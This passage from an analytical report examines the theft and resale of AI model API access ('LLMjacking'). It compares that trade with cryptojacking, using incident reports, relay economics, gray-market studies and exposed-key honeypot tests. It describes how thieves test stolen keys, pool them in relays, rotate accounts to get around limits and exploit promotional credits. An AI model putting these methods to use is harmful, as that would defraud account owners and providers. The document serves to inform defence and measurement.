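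The number of new campaigns is evidence against the prediction. The study's breakdown by size and starting year implies that about 850 Monero campaigns, each run by a thief or group of thieves, began in 2017. About 1,060 began in 2018, roughly a quarter more, even though the price fell that year. By April 2019, 98% of the newcomers had earned fewer than 100 coins. They may have been reacting to the previous year's prices, since people often take up a trade after hearing of others' profits. The number of files is also a crude measure of effort, because a criminal can repackage one program many times to get it past antivirus software.

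The researchers found about 3,800 Bitcoin-mining files from 2017, the year a coin reached $19,300, but the Bitcoin pools they could check had paid the thieves' wallets less than $5,000 in total. A hijacked computer competing against special-purpose chips earned almost nothing, whatever the coin was worth. Theft should respond to what an hour on a stolen machine earns (*v* in the thief's sum), and the coin's price is only one part of that. Similarly, a rise in a model's official price should attract thieves only if their customers will also pay more.

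Only the malware measurements support the prediction, and their support is moderate. Each website crawl covers a single point in time, and the crawls' methods differ too much for the results to form a series. Google's figures are shares, which can fall even as the number of break-ins rises.

### How concentrated was mining?

The evidence that a few operators took most of the revenue is stronger. The ten largest Monero campaigns received about 60% of the coins that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced, and Freebuf alone received 22%. Revenue was even more concentrated in dollars. Four of the ten had mined mainly when Monero was nearly worthless and earned less than $100,000 each, while the three best-paid took about $33 million of the $58 million. Most campaigns earned very little. The safer estimate is that 90% received fewer than 100 coins, based on the study's breakdown (2,013 of 2,235), although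 its text gives 99%.

Some of this concentration reflects the campaigns' age. Of the 15 campaigns that earned more than 10,000 coins, seven began in 2014 and none after 2016. The grouping method could also distort the result. It may have merged the campaigns of two thieves who hired the same criminal service to spread their miners, and it would have counted one thief's two completely separate operations as two campaigns. These errors would have to be very large to hide a market of roughly equal competitors.

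A few mining campaigns took most of the money, even though the tools were cheap. In underground forums an average Monero miner, disguised to get past antivirus software, cost $35, and some programmers gave theirs away in return for 2% of the proceeds. This made it easy to start, but the large campaigns had advantages that were harder to buy. Of the campaigns above 10,000 coins, 27% used their own domain names to hide the address of the mining pool, against 0.3% of those below 100 coins. The 27% is only four of 15 campaigns, so the difference is suggestive at best. Still, the concentration of income despite free mining software weakens the argument that free relay software will keep the resale of model access open to small operators.

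On websites the income was more spread out. The ten most profitable sites that Musch and colleagues found accounted for about 15% of all visitor time on sites with active miners. But a single operator can be behind many sites. The researchers found the same miner on 315 sites whose only common feature was that their owners had used uCoz, a free website service. The miner came with the banner that uCoz placed at the top of each page. Coinhive supplied even more sites. Of the 2,506 sites, 836 loaded its script directly, and another 940 loaded the script from elsewhere but connected to Coinhive's servers. About 70% of the sites therefore depended on a company that took 30% of what they mined. If the resale of model access develops in the same way, the concentration may be among the relays rather than the people who steal the keys.

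### No public ledger for model access

Nobody can yet test that by the same method, because stolen model access has no equivalent of the pools' public payment records. A relay's customers pay its operator privately, and their use appears only on the victim's bill and in the logs of the provider and the relay. An outsider who finds a relay can't look up its earnings, so can't work out its market share or the market's total size.

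Coinhive is the closest precedent. It identified its customers by keys rather than wallets and kept their balances private. Musch and colleagues found 570 of these keys but could not link them to wallets. The only income they could trace was about $15,000, in the balances of wallets that other mining scripts used. That is less than the estimated income of all the active sites over two days.

A model company could make some of the measurements that mining pools made possible for cryptojacking. If a relay sends requests on many stolen keys from the same few servers, the company can group the keys by server, much as Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil grouped malware by proxy, and add up the charges. The totals would show how much of the known theft on its own models went through each relay. They would not include the relay's income or its traffic to other companies, and an operator who spread requests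 over many servers would be counted as several smaller ones.

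## Incident reports on stolen model access

Because nobody can look up a relay's earnings, most of what outsiders know about stolen model access comes from security firms that investigated break-ins or watched thieves at work. Their reports contain two kinds of cost figures, which news stories often mix up. One is the most a thief could have spent, calculated from an account's limits and a model's prices. The other is what a thief actually spent.

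### Sysdig's reports, 2024–2025

In the attack that gave LLMjacking its name, thieves took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They had a script that could check credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. According to Brucato, the script only tested which models each credential could reach and how heavily the thieves could use them, without asking the models any real questions. Some requests also carried the signature of a free relay program, which Sysdig took in May 2024 as evidence that the thieves probably planned to sell the access.

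Four months later, in Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), Brucato's worst case of $46,080 a day rose to over $100,000. The new figure was also a calculation. Sysdig reasoned that a thief who used Claude 3 Opus, a newer and dearer Anthropic model, would cost the victim two to three times as much as one who used Claude 2. Its later figures imply an average price of $45 per million tokens for Opus, against $16 for Claude 2. If the quotas were the same, the maximum would be

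$46,080 × 45 / 16 = $129,600 a day.

Over several months, Sysdig also recorded more than 85,000 requests that attackers sent to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. About 61,000 came within three hours on July 11, 2024, and another 15,000 on July 24, while a typical day had a few hundred. Sysdig reported a tenfold increase in requests during July. Since two days account for about 89% of the total, the increase probably reflects one or two heavy users more than growth in the number of attackers.

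In October 2024, Sysdig said one attack had cost a victim $30,000 in three hours. MSSP Alert's *Sysdig* (2024), a trade-press article on the company's annual report, gives a bill of $24,000 to $30,000 for 80,000 calls in July. This is probably the burst of July 11, although Sysdig had earlier counted 61,000 calls. The range is exactly 30 to 37.5 cents a call, which looks more like an estimate from the number of calls than a figure from an invoice. The "victim" may also have been a decoy, since Sysdig had detailed logging switched on in the account it described in May and later mentioned its own cloud honeypots. If the estimate is roughly right, the thief was running up charges of $8,000 to $10,000 an hour, well above the $5,400 an hour calculated for Opus. The Opus figure was supposed to be a maximum, but quotas and prices differ between accounts and models, so charges can exceed it.

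Some thieves did not check whether an account logged prompts, so Sysdig could read theirs. About 95% of the prompts were role-play conversations, mostly sexual. Another user, whom Sysdig traced to a university in Russia, wanted help with a student project about a chatbot. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, so this user may have had few legal ways to reach the model. The sample leans towards careless thieves, since others avoided accounts that logged prompts or turned the logging off.

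The most informative numbers come from a relay described in Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). The relay sold 30 days of access for $30 and displayed its own statistics on a web page. In the 4.6 days between its last restart and Sysdig's snapshot, it handled 132,651 requests and 2.2 billion tokens. It held 36 keys, 32 of them for OpenAI.

The meter valued the tokens at $21,868 by pricing them all at the lower rate for text sent to a model. Sysdig averaged the rates for text sent and text written and got $49,596. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because an average request involved about 16,700 tokens, far more than a model normally writes in one reply. Most of the tokens must have been earlier conversation that the customer's software resent with each request.

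Each subscription brought in $1 a day, and the relay ran up between $4,777 and $10,833 a day in charges, so with *N* subscribers the cost ratio was between 4,777 / *N* and 10,833 / *N*. With 100 subscribers it would be 48 to 108, and with 1,000 about 5 to 11. Eighteen people were using the relay at the time of the snapshot, but the total number of subscribers is unknown.

The losses were also very uneven. More than 80% of the charges on the relay's meter were for Claude models on Amazon's cloud, and the relay held only one Amazon key at the time. Unless the operator had already used up and replaced other Amazon keys, one account owner was paying for most of the service.

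Sysdig's post also has an appendix that lists monthly losses of up to $12.96 million. Sysdig got these figures from ChatGPT, and they have no value as evidence. The entry for DeepSeek, a Chinese model company, gives a loss of $7,101 a month, but the stated rate comes to $3,551.

### The break-ins of October 2026

Other companies besides Sysdig have seen such thefts. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* covers a thief who tried to use hosted models in several Amazon cloud accounts in November 2024. Cohen and Fogel's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) describes a campaign that resold access to other people's AI servers. By October 2026, thieves were breaking into companies that store keys for many customers.

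*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms that disclosed break-ins that month. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, a cloud-security company. In every break-in that has been publicly described, the attackers searched the settings that customers had stored on the platform, especially for keys to AI services. One platform, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its break-in. Customers of another, OpenCode, reported on social media that they had been billed hundreds to thousands of dollars.

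Wiz could follow two of the stolen keys, which belonged to companies that had used them heavily through one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, the thief tested each key with a single request for Claude Fable 5.1, which was refused, and got an answer from Claude Opus 5.5 instead. For the next few days the keys received only 14 to 120 calls a day, with the calls to the two keys about a minute apart. Wiz thinks these calls were an automatic check that the keys still worked.

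Four days after the test, the thief began to use one of the keys heavily. The thief made about 800,000 calls with it in 30 hours, or about seven a second, before the victim's side shut it off. About 90% of the calls succeeded, and three quarters of the successful ones went to Anthropic's Opus models.

Unlike cryptojackers, thieves of model access can afford to wait. In Google's 2021 sample, attackers mostly installed mining software within seconds of the break-in, because every hour without mining was lost income. A thief can hold a stolen key until there are customers for it, as long as nobody cancels it. Waiting gives the owner time to replace the key, but a few dozen small calls a day are hard to spot among a company's own heavy traffic.

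### Google's cases

The fullest recent account is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published by its Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant on November 2, 2026. It draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss. The figures therefore come from large cases that Google chose to show and can't be used to estimate an average.

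The sample also leaves out small thefts, because a company that mistakes a few hundred dollars of theft for growth in its own use doesn't call Mandiant. Google, Sysdig, Wiz and Duggan's firm all sell security services, so they gain when customers take the threat seriously. Their detailed observations are more trustworthy than their claims about how fast the crime is growing.

Google labels one group in the report UNC6993. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized" and marks activity that Google has not yet tied to a known group. UNC6993 found a misconfigured key for a service account (an identity that software uses to log in) and used it to access the victim's models. The group then tried to create more keys and switch on related services. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google as saying the group was "quickly accumulating over $100,000 in billing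 charges".

Another thief signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts, chose premium models and kept replacing temporary accounts to get around usage limits. The thief also watched the cloud provider's billing page, and so probably knew how much the victims were being charged before they did.

Jet Night is Google's main example of a relay. It charges $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for similar legal plans, according to Duggan, so its customers save 40% to 76%. Google's judgment that the service depends on stolen keys to make a profit is plausible but not established. Jet Night has posted outage notices on Telegram, which would make sense if it lost its supply whenever owners canceled their stolen keys, but honest services have outages too.

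The best-known numbers in the report, 500,000 calls in under eight hours and nearly $1 million in charges, may not cover the same period. Sugue reports them separately. Duggan and Antipov (2026), whose *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* appeared on the Russian news site SecurityLab, attribute both numbers to Jet Night but give the eight-hour period only for the calls. If the whole sum came from those calls, each would have cost about $2, compared with 16 to 37 cents per request on the relay that Sysdig measured in early 2025. Programming assistants can send very long requests, so $2 is possible, but the charges may well have built up over a longer time.

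None of the reported cases supports TechRadar's claim that costs can reach six digits in six minutes. The fastest theft for which Google gives both an amount and a time cost over $100,000 in a day. Duggan describes a slower case in which a non-profit that evaluates AI lost about $600,000 over three weeks.

| Source | Amount | Period | Per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brucato | $46,080 | 1 day | $1,920 | Calculated maximum |
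| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 | 1 day | Over $4,200 | Calculated maximum |
| MSSP Alert | $24,000–30,000 | 3 hours | $8,000–10,000 | Charges, probably estimated |
| Sysdig, February 2025 | $21,868–49,596 | 4.6 days | $200–450 | Tokens used, at official prices, for all the relay's victims |
| Duggan, on the non-profit | About $600,000 | 3 weeks | About $1,200 | Charges, reported second-hand |
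| Muncaster, quoting Google | Over $100,000 | 1 day | Over $4,200 | Charges in cases Mandiant investigated |
| Antipov, on Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Unclear | Unclear | Google's estimate |

Actual charges have reached the maximum that Sysdig calculated in 2024, but only in a few extreme cases. It is unclear how much the account owners paid and how much the providers waived.

### From a stolen key to a subscription

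Selling access takes more work than stealing it. Someone first has to sort the stolen credentials by the models they reach and the limits on their use. Sysdig found programs that do this automatically and reported that thieves test credentials before selling them. The operator adds the working keys to the relay's pool, sells passwords in an online shop and counts the tokens customers use.

Even when customers pay a flat price, an operator who counts usage can see which keys are close to their limits and when the pool needs new ones. The operator can also use the counts to charge by use or restrict the heaviest customers. The relay on which Sysdig found the statistics kept a running total for each model and counted how many people were using it.

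Google found signs that some people steal access and others sell it. In one investigation, it saw two separate groups working together to break into a company's AI systems and make money from them. One case is weak evidence for a general pattern, and another thief in the report both stole access and sold it, setting up a relay inside the victim's own cloud account and offering well-known models under an invented brand, D1337-KAIROS.

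Many firms use a program such as LiteLLM to send their employees' requests to several models, and that program may hold keys to all of them. Google describes thieves who used a flaw in LiteLLM to gain administrator privileges. Those privileges may give a thief many keys at once, with no need to collect them one by one.

Mining crews also divided their work, but mostly before the break-in, when programmers sold miners and other criminals offered to spread them. Once a miner was running, one person could do the rest, as was probably the case with TeamTNT. RUBYCARP, a group described in Sysdig's 2024 annual report, made money from victims' computers for about a decade. A relay needs staff, or at least steady attention, after the break-in because keys keep failing. Investigators can also find a relay more easily than a miner's wallet because the relay advertises.

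Relays may spare key thieves the need to find customers, though, because a relay operator might buy the key outright. Read and McCarthy argue that such "LLM brokers" make stolen access easy to sell and so probably draw more people into stealing it. If brokers buy reliably, thieves can sell them stolen keys roughly as cryptojackers sold mined coins on exchanges. There are no good figures yet on what brokers pay.

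Some buyers may want stolen access in order to train other models. Two of the platforms in the October break-ins, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation needs so many answers that a single buyer could use up a stolen account's quota, without the many small customers a relay serves.

### Are thieves giving up mining?

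Google forecasts that thieves will "increasingly prioritize" LLMjacking over other theft of computing power. This is the first of the six predictions, that theft moves to whatever is easiest to sell, applied to the near future. A thief with only a model key can't mine cryptocurrency, so only cases in which the thief could have chosen either mining or LLMjacking test the prediction.

In Sysdig's September 2024 report and in Google's report, thieves with broad cloud credentials switched on model services that the victims had never used. In the break-in that Wiz followed, a script checked the account's limits for hosted models and for rented machines, and heavy use of the models began 22 seconds later. The thief apparently knew about both options and chose models, although the stolen key may not have allowed renting machines.

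Thieves also react quickly to what customers want. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, and one relay's developer added it the next day. Sysdig found another relay that already held 55 DeepSeek keys. DeepSeek was cheap, so a model's popularity must be part of the attraction, not only its official price.

These reports don't show how many thieves still mine. Sysdig, Wiz and Google wrote about these break-ins because the thieves had used models, so the samples leave out thieves with similar access who installed a miner instead. A proper test would count what thieves did in all break-ins where they could have either mined or used models. Google's figure of about 60% mining for the first half of 2024 came from a broader set of break-ins, but LLMjacking was only beginning then.

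Theft of model access is not clearly faster than cryptojacking either. Sysdig reported that attackers used one hijacked cloud account to start more than 500 mining machines every 20 seconds.

A rough comparison using the relay that charged $30 a month suggests that resale can easily earn more than inefficient mining for each dollar of the victim's bill, but needs many customers to out-earn efficient mining. This ratio matters because every account has limits, even though the thief doesn't pay the bill. Sysdig estimated that TeamTNT earned $1 from mining for every $53 of cloud costs. The relay would have matched that with between 90 subscribers (4,777 / 53) and 204 subscribers (10,833 / 53), which seems achievable for a service that had 18 people online at one moment. In the Parks case, mining cost only about $3.50 for each dollar earned, so the relay would have needed between about 1,400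 and 3,100 subscribers to match it.

A thief with a broad credential may be able to sell model access and mine cryptocurrency at the same time, because limits on models and limits on rented machines are usually separate. However, the mining might alert the owner and so end both.

The evidence so far moderately supports the prediction. Thieves who gain access to models do use and sell it, but nobody has shown that they mine less cryptocurrency as a result. They may also find something more profitable than either. According to a social media post that Read and McCarthy cite, a thief used keys stored on the platform Railway to steal about $371,000 in cryptocurrency during the October break-ins. Jet Night would have to sell about 6,200 monthly subscriptions to take in as much.

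## Market studies: who buys cheap unofficial model access

Relay operators can earn only what customers will pay, so demand for unofficial access limits the trade in stolen model access. Nobody has counted the buyers. The closest studies cover unofficial access in general, because customers and researchers posing as customers usually can't tell whether a relay runs on stolen keys.

### Researchers who buy

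Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found buyers through the published code of academic papers. They started with 2,113 papers with publicly released code that two leading AI conferences had accepted in 2024. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 (23%) used at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched GitHub for the addresses of these services, which led them to more projects and more addresses, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

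Zhang and colleagues call these services "shadow APIs", defined as services that sell access through their own accounts, get around the model companies' regional limits and do not document where their access comes from. The definition excludes open intermediaries such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses where it sends customers' requests.

Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where American companies restrict access to their models. Sixteen of the 17 services took Alipay or WeChat Pay, the main Chinese payment apps, and only three took cryptocurrency, so most of these customers were probably not trying to hide. Fifteen operators gave no verifiable identity. One service ran from a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university, and its catalogue listed the source of some models as unknown.

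The 23% figure is a better guide to demand than the count of 187 papers, because Zhang and colleagues chose the starting papers without regard to which services those papers used. It applies only to AI researchers who publish their code. Programmers, companies and criminals who use the same services rarely make the services' addresses public.

### Prices and what buyers received

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular services. By their price list, 12 of the 24 combinations of model and service were cheaper than the official API, three cost the same and nine cost more. One service sold OpenAI's and Google's models about 30% below the official price but charged five times the official price for DeepSeek's. Another charged 9% more than the official price for every OpenAI and Google model. Customers who pay more than the official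 price most likely can't get an official account or can't keep one.

To find out which model was answering, the researchers used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. This figure covers only these three services, though people often misread it as the share of all services or requests that are fake. It probably also overestimates how often sellers pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

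In four of the 11 mismatches, a small open-weight model seemed to have replaced a better one. In four others, the apparent substitute was the more expensive model. For example, a request for GPT-5-mini seemed to reach GPT-5, whose official price is five times as high. A seller gains nothing by that, so either LLMmap was wrong or the seller had access to GPT-5 that cost almost nothing. The apparent downgrades are also uncertain. At two services, "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics exam. Another model of about that size got 3% of the exam right, so a small model is very unlikely to have given all of those answers.

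Buyers can also get a degraded version of the right model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test at all three services but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy among these 24 combinations, so buyers could not have used price to avoid bad service. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found weak evidence that cheaper relays are less accurate. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, using 25 questions per model that the official version answers reliably and cheaper models tend to miss. Each question was asked five times. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official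 price were less accurate on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model pairs had switched between suspicious and normal. A customer who checks a relay once therefore learns little about next month's service. The sample leaves out relays that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English website, and those may be the most likely to sell stolen access.

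The real discount can be smaller than the advertised one. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, and at one of them Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account balance that the customer paid for the extra tokens. If a relay charges half the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to a 2,000-token request, the customer pays half price for 6,200 tokens, which is 55% more than the official API would charge for the input. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, also found services whose charges differed from their announced prices.

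### Free access turned into a service

Some people who want cheap access don't need a seller. Many AI companies let anyone use a model for free on a website or in an app, and programmers have written software that turns this free use into an API for other programs. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for such software and found 5,181 different projects. The researchers kept those in which they could trace a request from a user's program to a free product and back. An AI coding assistant did much of the tracing, and they checked its selections by hand. This left 513 projects with 1,588 routes to 64 services.

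Hou and colleagues left out routes that relied solely on developer keys, paid subscriptions or models on the user's own computer. Stolen API keys are developer keys, so the study measures a substitute for stolen access, not stolen access itself.

Programmers created 477 of the 513 projects (93.0%) in 2026, including 41 in July, 91 in September and 84 in October. Interest is clearly growing, but the 93% figure exaggerates how new the practice is. Of the 513 projects, 283 contain code older than the project itself, which programmers had copied or moved from earlier work. A search in late 2026 also can't find older projects that their owners had already deleted.

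On 304 routes (19.1%), the software could choose among several accounts or rotate through them. One relay can then use many free allowances, which makes it possible to serve paying customers. Hou and colleagues did not measure how many people used the software this way. The other routes are better suited to someone who wants a free API for personal use.

DeepSeek's website was the most common of the four biggest sources, with 105 projects. Its official API was already cheap, at $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens in December 2025. Some users may not be willing to pay even that, or programmers may have found the site easy to build on. The ten most popular projects had 89% of all the stars (GitHub's bookmarks), while the median project had one. This loosely resembles the concentration among mining campaigns, though stars are free to give and earn the programmer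 nothing.

### Reasons to buy

The obvious reason to buy unofficial access is price. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, a 2025 article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, reported that Chinese resellers usually sold API access at 70–90% below the official price. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* (2026), a report by the login company that owns Auth0, gives the same range for subscriptions. Chinese resellers often call their relays "transfer stations".

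Regional blocks matter at least as much, and buyers pay extra to get around them. According to ChinaTalk, an official Claude Pro subscription cost 199 yuan ($27) a month in China, a third more than Anthropic's price of $20. The same article lists access through an unofficial mirror site for 65 yuan ($9). People can often get past a block themselves with a foreign phone number, a foreign payment method and software that hides their location, but this adds cost and trouble, which a reseller takes on for a fee.

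An account obtained this way may be banned. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who took all the usual precautions and still lost their Claude accounts without warning. With a relay, the operator has to deal with the bans. Okta adds that some relays connect to several providers, so customers can keep working when one account fails.

The remaining reason to buy unofficial access is anonymity. A relay can hide the customer's internet address from the model company, and some relays take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details. But the operator can read every request, so a customer who wants privacy from Anthropic or OpenAI gives the same information to a stranger, who may sell it. This makes relays a poor choice for a company with trade secrets, but a better one for someone the model company would ban or report.

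Nobody has measured how buyers divide among these motives. The payment methods that Zhang and colleagues recorded suggest that researchers in China mostly want access, while the prices on criminal forums suggest that buyers there want low prices. Both groups are probably much larger than the group that needs to hide.

### Why a low price does not prove theft

A seller can undercut the official price in several ways, and most of them involve no stolen key.

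| Source of the low price | Who bears the cost | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and logins | The account's owner | Okta |
| Free tiers and trials | The model provider | Hou and colleagues |
| Promotional credits | The company that gave them | Okta |
| Shared subscriptions | The model provider, through lost sales | *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* |
| A cheaper model under another name | The customer | Zhang and colleagues |
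| Sale of customers' requests | The customer | Okta |

The newsletter article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also mentions corporate discounts and accounts opened with stolen or fraudulent payment cards. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials and companies' unprotected support chatbots as the usual sources. He adds that resellers sometimes use stolen cards, or pay and then have the bank reverse the payment.

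Poison Claude, a reseller that Okta investigated in mid-2026, is the clearest example of very low prices without stolen keys. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. According to its website, it pooled accounts on Amazon's cloud and used the $100 promotional credit that each one then came with. Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups. An unprotected status page listed 881 users. Another reseller, Ecomagent, attributed its low prices to startup credits and had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta sells protection against fake sign-ups, but the user counts come from the resellers' own servers.

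If Poison Claude could use all of a $100 credit, it would earn $5 to $15 per account, so it would profit only if an account cost less than that to open or buy. At official prices, the tokens would be worth 6.7 to 20 times that revenue. A relay that runs on stolen keys and has many subscribers can have a similar ratio, so an outsider can't use the ratio to tell fraud from theft either. For the same reason, Jet Night's much smaller discount doesn't show that its keys were stolen.

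Credits are harder to use on a large scale. The relay whose meter Sysdig read in early 2025 used at least $4,777 worth of tokens a day. With $100 of credit per account, it would have needed about 48 new accounts a day. Some operators do open accounts at that pace. Hou and colleagues cite a case in which attackers opened thousands of accounts at the coding company Kilo Code for the free credits, then resold the accounts or the access. They also cite the payments company Stripe, which suspected that 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies came from people opening multiple accounts.

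Stolen access is also for sale. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, a summary of a later Okta report, describes sellers on the messaging service Telegram who offer round-the-clock support, refunds and bulk discounts. They sell login tokens that malware has copied from infected computers, and a valid token lets the buyer into a paid account without a password. Gizmodo names Poison Claude as one of the marketplaces, although Okta's earlier investigation found that it was a relay that ran on promotional credits. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* distinguishes the relay from the marketplaces for stolen logins, and says that some AI companies now detect hijacked accounts, log the users out and remove their payment cards.

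Some sellers consider stolen accounts inferior to new ones. One offered Okta's researchers an account with an AI video company for $40 and said that a newly created account was better than a hacked one because the company was more likely to shut down the hacked one. The seller was a swindler, since the promised paid membership did not exist, but the claim makes sense. The owner of a hacked account may notice a strange bill and cancel the key, while nobody is watching the bill of an account that a fraudster opened.

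A single relay can mix all of these sources. One of the three services that Zhang and colleagues tested drew on more than 54 suppliers, and it labelled some of their offers as reverse-engineered, degraded or of undisclosed origin. The operator of such a relay may not know how much of its supply is stolen. No published study gives the stolen share for the whole market.

### How long the trade can last

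Illicit miners need no customers, so they can continue as long as the coin is worth money and computers are easy to break into. Resellers of stolen model access depend on buyers who have alternatives, and each group of buyers would leave for a different reason.

Buyers who want a low price are the least loyal. Besides the cheap legal access already mentioned, they can use a reseller that runs on promotional credits, and this competition limits what a thief can charge. If Poison Claude offers Anthropic's models at a tenth of the official price, a relay with stolen keys can't charge much more unless customers find it more reliable. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, claims that resold access to Claude is now cheap enough to compete with Chinese models, and that some relays charge nothing because they want the users' data. The post gives no measurements,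 but its claims fit the large discounts that ChinaTalk and Okta found.

Cheap legal models do less to draw away buyers in blocked regions, who will pay for access as long as the blocked models are better than the ones they can use legally. Tighter controls have not stopped these buyers so far. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a follow-up from 2026, reports that every new barrier, from phone verification to live face checks, has led to a business that helps people get past it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also expects the Chinese market to be hard to dismantle.

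People who need to hide from the provider have the strongest reason to keep buying unofficial access. Lower official prices and an end to regional blocks would not remove that reason, and these customers may pay more than the official price. They are probably too few to keep large relays in business, but a thief with one stolen key needs only one such customer.

Sellers open and close quickly. By April 2026, four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues had identified were closed. Some buyers lost access in the middle of research projects, but closures do not remove the reason for buying. Eleven of the 17 services ran on the same free relay program or a version of it, so a replacement is cheap to set up. Customers can also compare sellers on websites that test whether a relay delivers the advertised model.

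Stricter rules on free access could make stolen keys more valuable. If providers ended trials and promotional credits, resellers would lose their cheapest supply and prices would rise. Some buyers who only wanted a discount would give up, but those blocked from official access would still need a source, and relay operators would have more reason to buy stolen keys. A company that stops fake sign-ups without also protecting its paying customers' keys may therefore shift part of the cost onto those customers.

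## Honeypots, exposed keys and the time it takes to notice

A relay can use a stolen key only until somebody cancels it, and the owner's charges stop at the same moment. The life of a theft falls into four intervals:

1. Exposure to first abuse: the time between strangers gaining access to a key or server and the first unauthorized use.
2. First abuse to detection, or the detection lag: the time until the owner or the provider notices.
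3. Detection to revocation: the time until the key stops working.
4. Revocation to the next account: the time the thief needs to resume with somebody else's access.

The owner pays from the first abuse until the revocation, which is the *h* in the thief's sum.

### From exposure to first abuse

Cryptojackers automated their break-ins years ago. *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* (Mechler and Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that in Google's 2021 sample of hijacked machines, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in in 58% of cases. That percentage covers only mining cases "where timeline information was available", according to Hi-Network's quotation from the report. Attackers mined on 43 machines, so 58% represents at most 25 of them. Google concluded that scripts carried out the attacks and that a person could hardly have intervened, according to SC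 Magazine's *Vast majority of compromised Google Cloud Platform instances executed by cryptominers*.

The 22 seconds start at the break-in, so they leave out the time attackers needed to find the machine. Dark Reading's *Google Analyzes Methods Behind GCP Workload Attacks* reports that, in the same sample, attackers got into 40% of the machines in under eight hours, and the fastest break-in took about 30 minutes. Another 22-second figure, which does not concern mining, has circulated since March 2026. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between a break-in and its hand-off to a second criminal group was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

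Researchers can measure how quickly attackers find exposed keys by planting one. They leave a working key where a careless programmer might, restrict what it can do and record every use. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes such a test by the company Clutch Security, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times from a test by Cybenari. Both tests planted keys on GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and three public libraries of software packages.

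| Where the key was | Clutch Security | Cybenari, fastest time |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| Pastebin | Within several hours | 50 minutes |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Within several hours | 119 seconds |
| Docker Hub (packaged programs) | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Never | Under 60 seconds |

The tests agree on GitHub and roughly on Pastebin, but conflict on Docker Hub and npm. With only a few keys in each place, the result depends on which scanners happen to check there. Help Net Security does not give the number of keys, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement is chance.

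Other tests confirm the speed on GitHub. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports the first attack after one minute, and Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* describes thieves who found a key and began preparing to mine within five minutes. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test by the security firm Entro, which planted Amazon keys with access to AI models on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, though Cabra gives no number of keys either. Clutch Security's key on Reddit attracted a thief after one to five days.

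Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports the best-documented test. Codatus, which is developing a paid monitoring service for GitHub, put one Amazon key in each of 75 private projects and then made the projects public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, 38 of them after the project had become private again. But 126 of those uses came from one operation that only checked repeatedly for a day whether the keys still worked. One visitor, responsible for five uses, looked at what the accounts contained, and nobody used the keys to mine cryptocurrency or call an AI model.

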